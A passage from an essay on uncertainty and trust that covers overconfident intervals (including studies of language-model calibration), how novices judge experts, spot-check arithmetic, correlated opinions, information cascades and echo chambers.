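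Some of the narrowness may come from how people talk. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post written with Matthew Mandelkern, argues that people sensibly give up some accuracy to say something useful. A guest who expects to arrive at about half past five would be more accurate, but less helpful, if they promised to come between five and eight. One commenter replied that this doesn't excuse people who give a narrow range when asked for a 90% interval. That is fair, but a source who volunteers a range without naming a confidence level may well mean something narrower than 90%. If "30 inches, give or take 8" is really a 50% interval, the 90% interval is plus or minus about 20.

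The way a researcher asks also matters. The same post cites an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave the whole interval at once, but 57% when they set the low and high ends separately. Block and Harper found that people were less overconfident after writing down their own best guess, but receiving another person's guess didn't help in the same way. Hu and Simmons (2019) were surprised to find, in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, that asking people to spread probability over all possible outcomes usually made them more overconfident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed.

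### Language models and their intervals

Language models tested in 2025 and 2026 were also overconfident. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small models to estimate orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% intervals and 64% when it was asked for 99%, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to how often its intervals were right.

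*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 larger models a news search tool and 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. None of the models' 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. Most models scored above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still contained only 68% of the answers, so much of the width was in the wrong places. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have released stronger models since, so the shortfall may be smaller now.

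*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average squared error of 0.227 on 300 yes-or-no questions sampled from a prediction market. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, typically score between 0.15 and 0.20 on different but similar questions.

A listener can correct an overconfident source without understanding its methods if the source has a track record. Epstein and colleagues did this using conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, measured how far the true answers fell outside the source's intervals, and calculated how much wider the intervals had to be to contain 99% of them. They then widened the intervals for new questions by that amount. About 99% of the new answers fell inside, and the interval score improved by 54%. The method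 works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so a correction based on twenty quiet springs wouldn't work in a year like 1997.

### When wider is worse

Widening every range to be safe would make some of them too wide, because even if people and machines are usually overconfident, they are underconfident in many cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but most were underconfident on easy tests. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models were 34% confident of coming within one year of the truth, when the real chance was about 10%, and 81% confident of coming within 20 years, when the real chance was 92%.

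Researchers have long found this pattern in people too, and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises partly because people's confidence changes too little with difficulty. Someone who is about 75% confident on every question will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Models built to reason at length were better calibrated on the life expectancy task. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and their average chance of being right was 54.2%.

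The economists in the Philadelphia survey are also overconfident in some forecasts and underconfident in others. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, compares their squared errors with the variances implied by their forecasts. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were on average two to four times the variances, so the forecasters' standard deviations should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as large. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they overestimated their uncertainty. The estimates are rough, especially for inflation, where chance could explain the apparent overconfidence at long range.

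*Wide of the Mark* even found that people's ranges are too wide when they predict chance events with known odds. That fits Soll and colleagues' explanation, since people who know the odds have little ignorance to leave out. In another experiment, described by Block and Harper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the low and high ends of 80% ranges. They then showed a second group the median answer for each end and asked for the odds that each number was too high. The second group's answers implied 32% intervals that would have contained the truth 48% of the time.

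Widening a good range makes it worse. If the hydrologist's standard error really is 5 inches, her 90% interval has an expected score of about 21, and doubling its width raises that to 33 (lower is better). A newcomer who doubled every range would also carry furniture upstairs in many springs when the river was unlikely to reach the house.

How much you widen a source's range should therefore depend on the question and the source's record. For a forecast of tomorrow's river level from an agency that makes one every day, copying the stated range may be about right. For an unfamiliar question or a forecast a year or more ahead, the evidence supports widening the range by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5. The newcomer's 20% doubt about the hydrologist widened her 90% interval by a factor of 1.7, which falls within those bounds.

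### Starting from nothing

Sometimes there is no source to copy. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what someone with no information should believe. The oldest answer is a flat prior, which gives equal credence to equal ranges of possibilities. The newcomer's credence of 0.5 that the river would reach 52 feet was a flat prior over two possibilities.

But the probability you get from a flat prior depends on how you describe the question. Suppose a flood crest has to travel 60 miles to the town, and the newcomer knows only that this will take between 10 and 30 hours. A flat prior over the time gives a 50% chance that the crest arrives within 20 hours. The newcomer could express the same knowledge by saying that the crest moves at between 2 and 6 miles an hour. To arrive within 20 hours, it must move at 3 miles an hour or more, and a flat prior over the speed gives that a 75% chance.

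One fix is to use a flat prior over the logarithm, which gives 63% whether the newcomer works with time or speed. But if the newcomer counts the hours from a warning issued ten hours before the crest set off, the possible times run from 20 to 40 hours and the same method gives 58%. Flat priors work best where the possibilities are symmetrical, as when a prize is in one of three identical boxes.

Another answer is to use a set of probabilities instead of one. The newcomer might say only that the chance is between 50% and 75%. This is the imprecise credence from the painted coin puzzle. It represents ignorance more accurately than a single number does, but if the set is too large, evidence can't shrink it.

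Suppose the newcomer knows so little about whether a flood is coming that their set of credences includes every probability between 0 and 1. A gauge then gives a reading that is ten times as likely if a flood is coming. By Bayes' rule, a credence of 50% rises to 91%, but a credence of 0.1% rises only to about 1%, and lower credences end up lower still. The set still includes every probability between 0 and 1, and a hundred more such readings wouldn't change that, so the newcomer would never learn anything from the gauge.

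Leaving out the extremes solves this. A set running from 10% to 90% would move to between 53% and 99% after the reading. But somebody has to choose the limits, and choosing 10% over 1% looks as arbitrary as choosing time over speed. The newcomer does at least have a range wide enough to reflect how little they know.

Using a set of probabilities also makes decisions harder. The philosopher Adam Elga, who defended New Reflection, imagines two bets. One wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose credence in the event runs from 10% to 90% could refuse each bet in turn as too risky. Defenders of sets can reply that a sensible person would consider the bets together, but people don't always know what they will be offered next.

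The remaining option is to have no probability at all. Roussos's example of the London hurricane supports this for claims that a person has never considered. They can then decide by comparing outcomes, for instance by choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. The newcomer would carry the furniture upstairs, since losing an afternoon is better than losing the furniture. But under the same rule they would carry it up every day, because a flood is always possible. To avoid that, they need some idea of when a flood is more likely, which is a judgment of probability.

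All of these positions have serious problems, but the choice between them matters much less once a good source is available. Suppose a forecaster the newcomer trusts says the crest will take 18 hours, with a standard error of 2 hours. A newcomer who started with a flat prior over the time should now think there is an 84% chance that it arrives within 20 hours, and one who started with a flat prior over the speed should think 89%. The forecast has narrowed the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 5.

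## Choosing whom to trust without being an expert

A forecast helps the newcomer only if it comes from a good forecaster, and picking one seems to require the knowledge of rivers that the newcomer lacks. Plato raises this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Jurors face it too when expert witnesses disagree. The legal scholars Hans and Saks quote Judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how a jury can judge between two statements that both rest on experience the jurors lack.

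Worsnip describes a sharper version of the problem, from the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen. To find out whether an expert is usually right, you have to learn the right answers without taking the expert's word for them. But if you can do that, you hardly need the expert.

### What a novice can observe

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can sometimes decide which experts to trust by judging the people instead of their claims. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other professional assessments, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that none of the five helps much when a novice is really at a loss.

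Novices can't check most of the statements in an expert's argument, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one of two hydrologists answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

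Agreement is easier to observe, but how people came to agree matters more than how many of them do. Suppose Ruth, one of the hydrologists, predicts a flood in 80% of the years that have one and in 20% of the years that don't. A newcomer who starts at 50% should move to 80% when she predicts a flood. If Carl then agrees with her, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flood by

(chance that Carl agrees if Ruth is right) / (chance that Carl agrees if Ruth is wrong).

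If Carl has the same record and works independently, he agrees with Ruth 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. The ratio is 4, so the newcomer's confidence in Ruth's view should rise from 80% to 94%. If Carl repeats whatever Ruth says, the ratio is 1 and the newcomer should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that Carl's agreement can be uninformative even if he often disagrees, for example if he repeats Ruth's view 40% of the time whether she is right or wrong. If he checks her work, and agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, the newcomer should move to 86%.

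Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions can still add evidence. One reason to agree is that followers choose whom to follow. If Carl knows enough to avoid bad forecasters, his copying Ruth is evidence that she is a good one. The harder problem for a novice is telling how independent experts are. As Levy points out, scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from the "groupthink" that climate contrarians allege.

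Credentials record the judgement of people who could assess the expert. They are hard to forge, but a campaign can recruit people who have them. Levy notes that campaigners against mainstream science won over Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and that such campaigners also set up their own institutions and prizes.

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, a novice learns something useful about a report just by finding out who funded it. Funders can make their influence harder to see, as the tobacco industry did by paying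 for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder to notice, because no colleague will point it out.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. A novice can use them without already being an expert, because checking an old prediction doesn't require the ability to make one. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert trained or recommends.

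Track records can mislead too. A tipster could tell half of 1,024 strangers that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat the split among those who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, one person will have seen ten correct predictions in a row. Other records are hard to interpret. In an example from Levy, a customer whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that disputes rarely last when the record is clear. Track records are therefore less useful for current disputes, but it also means that earlier novices have settled many questions by looking at results.

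### Whether laypeople can do this easily

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge whom to believe about global warming. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, responsiveness to criticism and consensus. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers in the field, up to the field's leaders and prizewinners. Signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, invented data and funding from someone with a stake in the answer. Experts are unresponsive to criticism if they avoid peer review or keep repeating claims without answering objections. Anderson thinks laypeople should accept any consensus among experts who pass these tests, and suspend judgement if there is none.

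Anderson illustrates responsiveness with a man who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Anybody can see that he hasn't answered. But if he had replied that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, a layperson couldn't have told that this was false. Anderson accepts that it would look like a rational answer to them, so her test can miss people who invent a reply.

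Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria mostly measure whom society treats as an expert, not who is reliable. Someone who thinks scientific institutions favour researchers who believe in climate change won't be reassured to learn that those institutions have honoured such researchers. Levy argues more generally that people on both sides of a dispute look for credentials from institutions they already trust. In Levy's view, people can use the criteria to extend trust from old sources to new ones, but not to create it, so the criteria help only people who already trust reliable sources.

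Status may also fail to settle a dispute between respected institutions. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of two Ebola vaccines, but parliament suspended the trials in 2015 after the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a society of eminent professors, objected that one of them wasn't safe. A layperson could have favoured the Authority because assessing trials was its job, or the Academy because its members were distinguished. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement wouldn't have helped someone deciding whether to volunteer.

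Anderson's procedure is nevertheless easy for many people, including a newcomer who trusts universities in general and wants to know what they say about the climate. Worsnip suggests a compromise of treating people with expert status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. That is sensible where visible results support the status, as with engineers, who have it partly because people can see that their bridges stay up.

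### Whether the source admits ignorance

Skipper proposes in *The Humility Heuristic* that admitting what you don't know is another sign that you are worth trusting. Suppose a foreign minister says at a press conference that the government doesn't know whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction. The minister is then asked whether a policy would have a certain effect, and says yes. Skipper argues that the first answer is a reason to trust the second more.

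Let p be a claim, T the event that the source asserts it, and H the event that the source admits ignorance about something else. The heuristic is then

P(p | T and H) > P(p | T).

To see when it holds, we can use Bayes' rule to write the chance that the source is wrong about p:

P(not p | T and H) = P(T | not p and H) × P(not p | H) / P(T | H).

Skipper proves that an admission of ignorance lowers the chance that a source is wrong if three conditions hold. Sources who admit ignorance must be less likely to assert p when it is false, which reduces the first term. The admission must not itself be evidence against p, so that the second term doesn't grow. It must also not make the source less likely to assert p, so that the denominator doesn't shrink.

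The last two conditions usually hold because the questions are unrelated, but they can fail when the questions are similar. If a friend doesn't know the capital of Italy but confidently names the capital of France, you might suspect a lucky guess or a joke. The first condition matters most, and it fails when people have no choice about admitting ignorance. A pupil who has to admit to the French teacher that he can't translate a sentence may still bluff elsewhere.

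Admitting ignorance also stops being a sign of a careful forecaster when bluffers learn to imitate it. Suppose half of all forecasters are careful, and predict a flood 80% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. The other half are bluffers, who predict a flood half the time either way. A newcomer who starts at 50% and can't tell the two apart should move to 65% on hearing a flood predicted. Now suppose 60% of careful forecasters admit that they don't know when the ice will break up, but only 10% of bluffers do. A newcomer who hears both the admission and the prediction should move to 76%. If 60% of bluffers learn to make the admission, it no longer helps distinguish the two groups, and the newcomer should move only to 65%. If 90% of bluffers make it, it is slight evidence that the forecaster is a bluffer, and the newcomer should move only to 62%.

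Skipper considers a corrupt politician who professes ignorance about free education to be believed about fossil fuels. Skipper replies that people can exploit any useful heuristic, for instance by bribing experts to endorse them, and that the benefits outweigh this risk. But professing ignorance about an unrelated subject is easier than bribing an expert, because it requires no money or other sacrifice. It is safer to give weight to admissions that could hurt the source. For example, a flood-wall contractor who says that a house may not need a wall risks losing a sale.

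### Who becomes an expert

Even honest and capable experts can give a misleading picture of a subject if they chose to study it because they already believed in it. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, points out that physicists are unlikely to spend their careers on string theory unless they already think it promising. Lewis discounted philosophers of religion for a similar reason. The essay reports that 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. It raises the same worry about people who have spent the most time thinking about the risks of AI.

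Most specialists in a field can believe a false theory even if none of them is biased. Suppose a theory is false, and 1,000 students each see one piece of evidence about it, which misleads 200 of them into finding the theory promising. If half of those 200 specialise in the theory, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the field ends up with 100 believers and 40 doubters. If the theory were true and the evidence favoured it for 800 students, the same rates would produce 400 believers and 10 doubters. Most specialists believe the theory in both cases, so learning only that most of them do is no evidence for it. The exact share of believers, 71% if the theory is false and 98% if it is true, would be informative, but only to someone who knew how students choose their fields.

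One commenter on *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argued that fully rational experts would come to agree whatever evidence they started with. The author answered that experts would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another reply was that physicists do reliably reach a consensus once good evidence appears. If so, selection matters most in fields where such evidence comes slowly or not at all.

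A novice can partly correct for selection by asking people in neighbouring fields, such as physicists who don't work on string theory. These physicists know less about string theory, but they didn't enter physics because they believed in it. Specialists who changed their minds after years of study are also informative, because they abandoned the opinion that drew them to the field.

Selection also affects which experts a novice hears from. A court that hears one expert from each side sees an even split, whether the profession divides 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. The most prominent experts tend to be those who look most expert. Suppose an expert's apparent skill is the sum of real skill and polish, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Then on average, half of an expert's apparent lead over the average colleague is polish. The share rises if experts work on their polish because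 it is rewarded.

### Spot checks

A novice can also learn one small part of a subject well and use that knowledge to test people. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes this as suspending trust in others' judgement and investigating a question as deeply as possible, ideally until one can keep up with experts on that point. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and investigated there whether insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria.

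The usual case for the nets rests on randomised trials. Karnofsky read the original studies and learned that some of the researchers had visited homes every day or week to make sure people used the nets properly, which charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now give out. Some people also pointed to falling malaria figures, but in at least one case these were estimates based on the assumption that nets reduce malaria. The conventional view still held up fairly well, which Karnofsky calls unusual for this kind of investigation.

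Nobody can do this often, and Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust. He therefore investigates a small part of a topic, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He warns that an amateur can misunderstand even the small part, and that a good expert may not have studied it closely, so he looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive, not just people who agree with him. Some checks take much less work. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes looks up the original, and he has often found that the critic misrepresented it.

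How much should a successful check raise one's trust? Suppose a source makes many claims, and a fraction r of them are right. Someone who has no idea what r is might start with a flat prior from 0 to 1, also called a uniform prior. If they check n claims at random, the chance that all are right is rⁿ. Bayes' rule then weights each value of r by rⁿ, so the chance that the next claim is right is the weighted average of r:

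∫ rⁿ⁺¹ dr / ∫ rⁿ dr = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. One successful check gives 2/3 and ten give 11/12, or about 92%. It takes 98 to reach 99%. If one of ten claims turns out to be wrong, the chance for the next falls to 10/12, or 83%.

This is the chance that a single claim is right, but a conclusion may depend on many claims. After n successful checks, the chance that the next m claims are all right is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If ten claims in a report check out and 100 remain, the chance that the remaining claims are all right is only about 10% (11/111). That matters little if the errors are minor, but a great deal if the report's argument fails when any one claim is wrong.

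The uniform prior is also debatable. A newcomer might instead think that half of all sources are right 99% of the time and the other half 70%. After ten successful checks, the next claim would then have a 98% chance of being right, compared with 92% under the uniform prior.

The calculation does not hold when the source chooses which claims get checked. A source who knows that ten claims are solid can offer those ten, however bad the others are. The chance of passing all ten checks is then 1 whatever r is, instead of r¹⁰, so passing them is no evidence about r. Under the uniform prior, the chance that any other claim is right stays at 1/2. An error among the ten would still be very informative, because it would show that even the source's best claims are unreliable. The checker should therefore pick claims at random, after the source has committed to all of them.

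Random choice doesn't help if the claims that matter most are of a different kind from those anyone can check. The newcomer can compare a forecaster's daily river levels with the gauge, but a record flood tests different skills. Suppose there is a chance k that the source is equally accurate on both kinds of claim, and that otherwise the two accuracies are unrelated. After n successful checks, the chance that an uncheckable claim is right is

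k × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − k) × 1/2.

However many checks succeed, this can't exceed (1 + k)/2. The table compares the three cases.

| Successful checks | Random checks, same kind of claim | Random checks, 50% chance that accuracy carries over | Source chooses the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 71% | 50% |
| 98 | 99% | 74.5% | 50% |

In the middle case, the novice would do better to find out whether accuracy on easily checked claims extends to uncheckable ones than to check more easy claims. Even 50% may be too high for a source that benefits from being believed, since it can mislead most safely where nobody can check.

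### Whether better than chance is enough

Being better than a coin toss at identifying experts isn't always enough to solve the circularity problem for novices. In the earlier break-even example, full deference was worthwhile only if the newcomer picked the good source more than 80% of the time.

In general, picking better than chance is enough to justify full deference only if the bad source's expected squared error exceeds the newcomer's by no more than the newcomer's exceeds the good source's. In that example, the newcomer's error was 100 and the good source's was 25, a difference of 75, so the bad source's could be at most 175, but it was 400. The condition may hold when the choice is between two qualified hydrologists, but probably not when it is between a hydrologist and a crank.

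The reply is a stronger defence of partial deference. If the newcomer picks the better source 60% of the time, the chosen source has an expected squared error of 175. If the source's errors are unbiased and independent of the newcomer's, the newcomer can reduce their own expected squared error from 100 to about 64 by giving the source a weight of about 36%. Choosing the source by coin toss reduces it to 68, so a slight ability to judge experts adds little in this case.

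Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose three independent signs, such as credentials, funding and responsiveness to criticism, each favour the better source 65% of the time. In about a third of cases, all three favour the same source, which is then the better one 86% of the time, enough for full deference. When they disagree, the source favoured by two of them is the better one only 65% of the time, and the newcomer should defer partially. But the signs may not be independent, since a well-funded campaign can hire a professor and a polished debater and set up a respectable-looking institute.

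Levy's argument also casts doubt on the assumption that novices do better than chance. If someone trusts the wrong institutions, the signs they use to judge sources may favour the worse source most of the time, and applying those signs more carefully would only make them more confident in it. The best protection is to rely where possible on results that don't depend on anyone's word. The newcomer can compare past spring outlooks with how high the river rose, or ask the neighbour for earlier guesses, without knowing any hydrology. A few ordinary springs would be a fair test of both forecasters, though not of how well they would predict an extreme year.

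## Trust within a community

Other residents of East Grand Forks have dealt with the weather service, the flood-wall contractor and the neighbour for years, so the newcomer can ask them how reliable each has been. Their answers help a great deal if they rest on separate experiences, but much less if the residents all got their opinions from one another.

### What a community adds

Members of a community can judge a source better by pooling their experience than by relying only on their own. Under the uniform prior used earlier for spot checks, a newcomer who has checked three of a forecaster's claims and found them all correct should give the next one an 80% chance of being correct. If 30 residents have each checked three different claims and found no errors, pooling their results raises that to 91/92, or about 99%. This works only if residents report failures as readily as successes.

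A community can also punish deceit. Suppose a contractor can make $2,000 by selling a resident a useless flood wall, but will lose $500 of that resident's future business. Cheating is still profitable if the resident tells nobody, but if the resident tells 20 neighbours who would each have spent $500, the contractor loses another $10,000. The threat of lost business deters only lies that somebody will eventually detect, and it doesn't make an honest source more accurate.

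Members can also divide up the work of finding things out, so that one studies pumps, another studies insurance, and each takes the other's word. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust in which people stop asking whether something will do its job, as climbers do when they trust a rope. Nguyen argues that people often have to trust this way because their minds are limited and they can't keep questioning everything they rely on. The drawback is that people who trust this way don't check, so if one resident studies the pumps and 99 take that resident's word, a hundred people share an opinion that rests on one investigation.

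### How much a hundred opinions are worth

Statistics can measure this loss. Suppose n people make estimates that each have a variance of s², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the variance of the average is

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

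If n people's estimates each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/n). With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.307s². The average of k independent estimates has variance s²/k, so these 100 people are worth 1/0.307, or about three, independent ones. Ten people with the same correlation are worth 2.7, and a million are worth 3.3. Adding people reduces only the second term, (1 − r)/n, and not the first term, r, which comes from the mistakes they share.

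If each resident's hunch about the river has a standard error of 10 feet, the average of 100 independent hunches has a standard error of 1 foot. If the residents' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the standard error of the average is 5.5 feet, slightly worse than the weather service's 5 feet.

Deferring creates this kind of correlation even when it makes every individual more accurate. Earlier, the newcomer did best by giving a weight of 0.2 to an independent hunch and 0.8 to the forecast, which cut the expected squared error from 100 to 20. Suppose 100 residents with independent hunches do the same, and the mayor averages their opinions. The average of their original hunches would have had an expected squared error of 1, but the average of their new opinions has one of about 16, because they now share most of the forecast's error.

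### How a cascade starts

A community can lose information even faster when its members see what others do but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) presented the classic model of this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose that residents decide one after another whether to put sandbags around their houses. Each starts with a credence of 0.5 in a flood and has one private sign, such as a damp cellar, that is right 70% of the time. They can see their neighbours' sandbags but not their cellars. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, follow the first few people through such a sequence:

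1. Ann has nobody to copy, so she follows her own sign. Say it points to a flood, and she puts out sandbags.
2. Bob can infer Ann's sign from her sandbags. If his own sign also points to a flood, he copies her. If it points the other way, the two signs cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two houses with sandbags. Ann's sign certainly pointed to a flood and Bob's probably did. Even if Carol's own sign points the other way, she should have a credence of about 57% in a flood, so she puts out sandbags whatever her sign says.
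4. Dan knows that Carol would have put out sandbags in any case, so he learns nothing from hers. He is in the position she was in and does the same, as does everyone after him.

From Carol onwards, the residents are in an information cascade, which means that their actions no longer depend on their private information. If Ann and Bob had both left their houses alone, everyone after them would have done so too. If they had acted differently from each other, Carol would have been in Ann's position.

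A cascade is very likely to start early. In this example, the chance that one has started is 79% after two people and 99.96% after ten. About 25% of cascades are wrong, so however many residents act in sequence, they end up right only about 75% of the time. A resident who ignores everybody else is right 70% of the time, and three residents who told one another their signs and went with the majority would be right 78% of the time.

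The residents in the cascade haven't made a mistake. Carol does better by copying than by following her own sign, but copying hides her sign from everyone else. A newcomer who sees sandbags around a thousand houses should be only about 75% sure of a flood, as if she had seen just the first two. If she mistook them for a thousand separate judgements, she would be almost certain.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can end it. If a hydrologist whose public statements are right 80% of the time says there will be no flood, the next resident's credence in a flood drops from 75% to 43%, which is close enough to even for residents to follow their own signs again. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, this explains why whole societies sometimes conform for years and then suddenly change their behaviour.

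The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes patients who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the transplant queue refused them. A patient who knew that the first refusal was for a reason specific to that person, such as being on holiday, would have no grounds to copy it.

### Whether people behave this way

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by having people guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Participants took turns seeing a private draw from the urn and announcing a prediction, and they were paid if they were right. Cascades usually formed when the early predictions agreed enough to make copying rational. But participants did much worse when counting the earlier predictions pointed to the wrong urn, with error rates of up to 50%. Many may have counted predictions instead of working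 out what each one revealed.

Later experiments strengthened that doubt. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayes' rule did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a larger version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the deductions the theory requires.

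People who put too much weight on their own opinions are less accurate than they could be, but they help their community because their actions continue to reveal what they know. If Carol had stubbornly followed her own sign, Dan would have learned something from her. Experts aren't always this stubborn, though. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues also describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

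### Stating your own impression separately

The obvious remedy is to share private information as well as conclusions. If every resident could see everyone else's signs, the evidence would keep growing and they would eventually settle on the right answer. In practice, people can report two credences. One is their independent impression, or what they would believe if they didn't know what anyone else thought. The other is their final view, which takes other people's opinions into account.

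*tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that anyone who updates on others' opinions also share the probability they held before updating. Someone comparing two vaccines might say that a web search favours one of them, and that they personally had fewer side effects from it. The listener can then count the search once, however many people repeat it, and treat the side effects as new evidence. The essay also advises people to name their source for anything they pass on. If five friends all name Alice as their source for a claim, someone who knows that she relied on a badly analysed study can discount all five reports at once.

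If the mayor collects the hundred residents' independent hunches and combines them with the forecast, the expected squared error is just under 1, compared with 16 from averaging their final views. The residents can still act on their final views, so they lose nothing by reporting their hunches as well.

But the gain is much smaller if the impressions weren't independent to begin with. If the residents' hunches have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they all remember the flood of 1979, the mayor can reduce the expected squared error only to about 14, compared with about 17 from averaging their final views. People also can't easily separate their own impressions from what they have heard. A newcomer whose hunch is really a half-remembered radio forecast may sincerely report it as an independent impression.

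Another limit is that people may not report their impressions honestly. Bikhchandani and colleagues concentrate on actions partly because actions may be more credible than words. A resident who spends a weekend filling sandbags probably does expect a flood, but a contractor can claim to expect one just to sell a flood wall. Even honest people may hesitate to report an impression that makes them look foolish or disloyal, though the group often most needs to hear those impressions.

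### Missing voices and distrusted ones

A community can also mislead its members by keeping outside opinions from them or by teaching them to reject those opinions. Nguyen (2018) argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that people often confuse these two problems. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they may hear those voices often but have already learned to distrust them.

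Bubbles form easily. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, who report every development in opera and ballet but don't mention that the country is sliding into fascism. Each professor is trustworthy, but together they leave too much out. People in a bubble also hear more agreement than they should, and may take it as evidence. If someone picks friends for their belief in the Paleo diet, the friends' agreement is no reason to be more confident in it, even if each of them reached that belief independently.

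Hearing the missing voices usually bursts a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a leader warns followers that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs because they want to hide the truth. When outsiders do deny them, the leader's prediction comes true. A follower with a credence of 70% in the leader's story might think outsiders would be 95% likely to deny it if it were true and 80% likely if it were false. Hearing the denial should then raise the follower's credence to about 73%. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of warning evidential preemption.

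In an extreme case Nguyen describes, members of an online forum believed that prominent Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant called Comet Ping Pong. One member, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members concluded that Welch was an actor paid by the conspirators.

Some researchers have found that liberals and conservatives visit largely the same news sites, and concluded that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen replies that these findings are evidence only against bubbles, because people can read a news site every day and believe none of it.

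### Whether people inside are irrational

The members of an echo chamber may reason well from what they believe. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to one. A child can't be blamed for trusting them. When the teenager later meets the outside world, they investigate new sources energetically, test them against what they already believe and reject the ones that fail. These are good habits, but here they lead the teenager further from the truth.

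The philosopher Quassim Cassam puts more of the responsibility on the individual. He gives the example of Oliver, who believes that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Cassam considers Oliver gullible about conspiracy websites and cynical about the mainstream media. Nguyen accepts that some people arrive at such beliefs through faults like these, but thinks that others don't.

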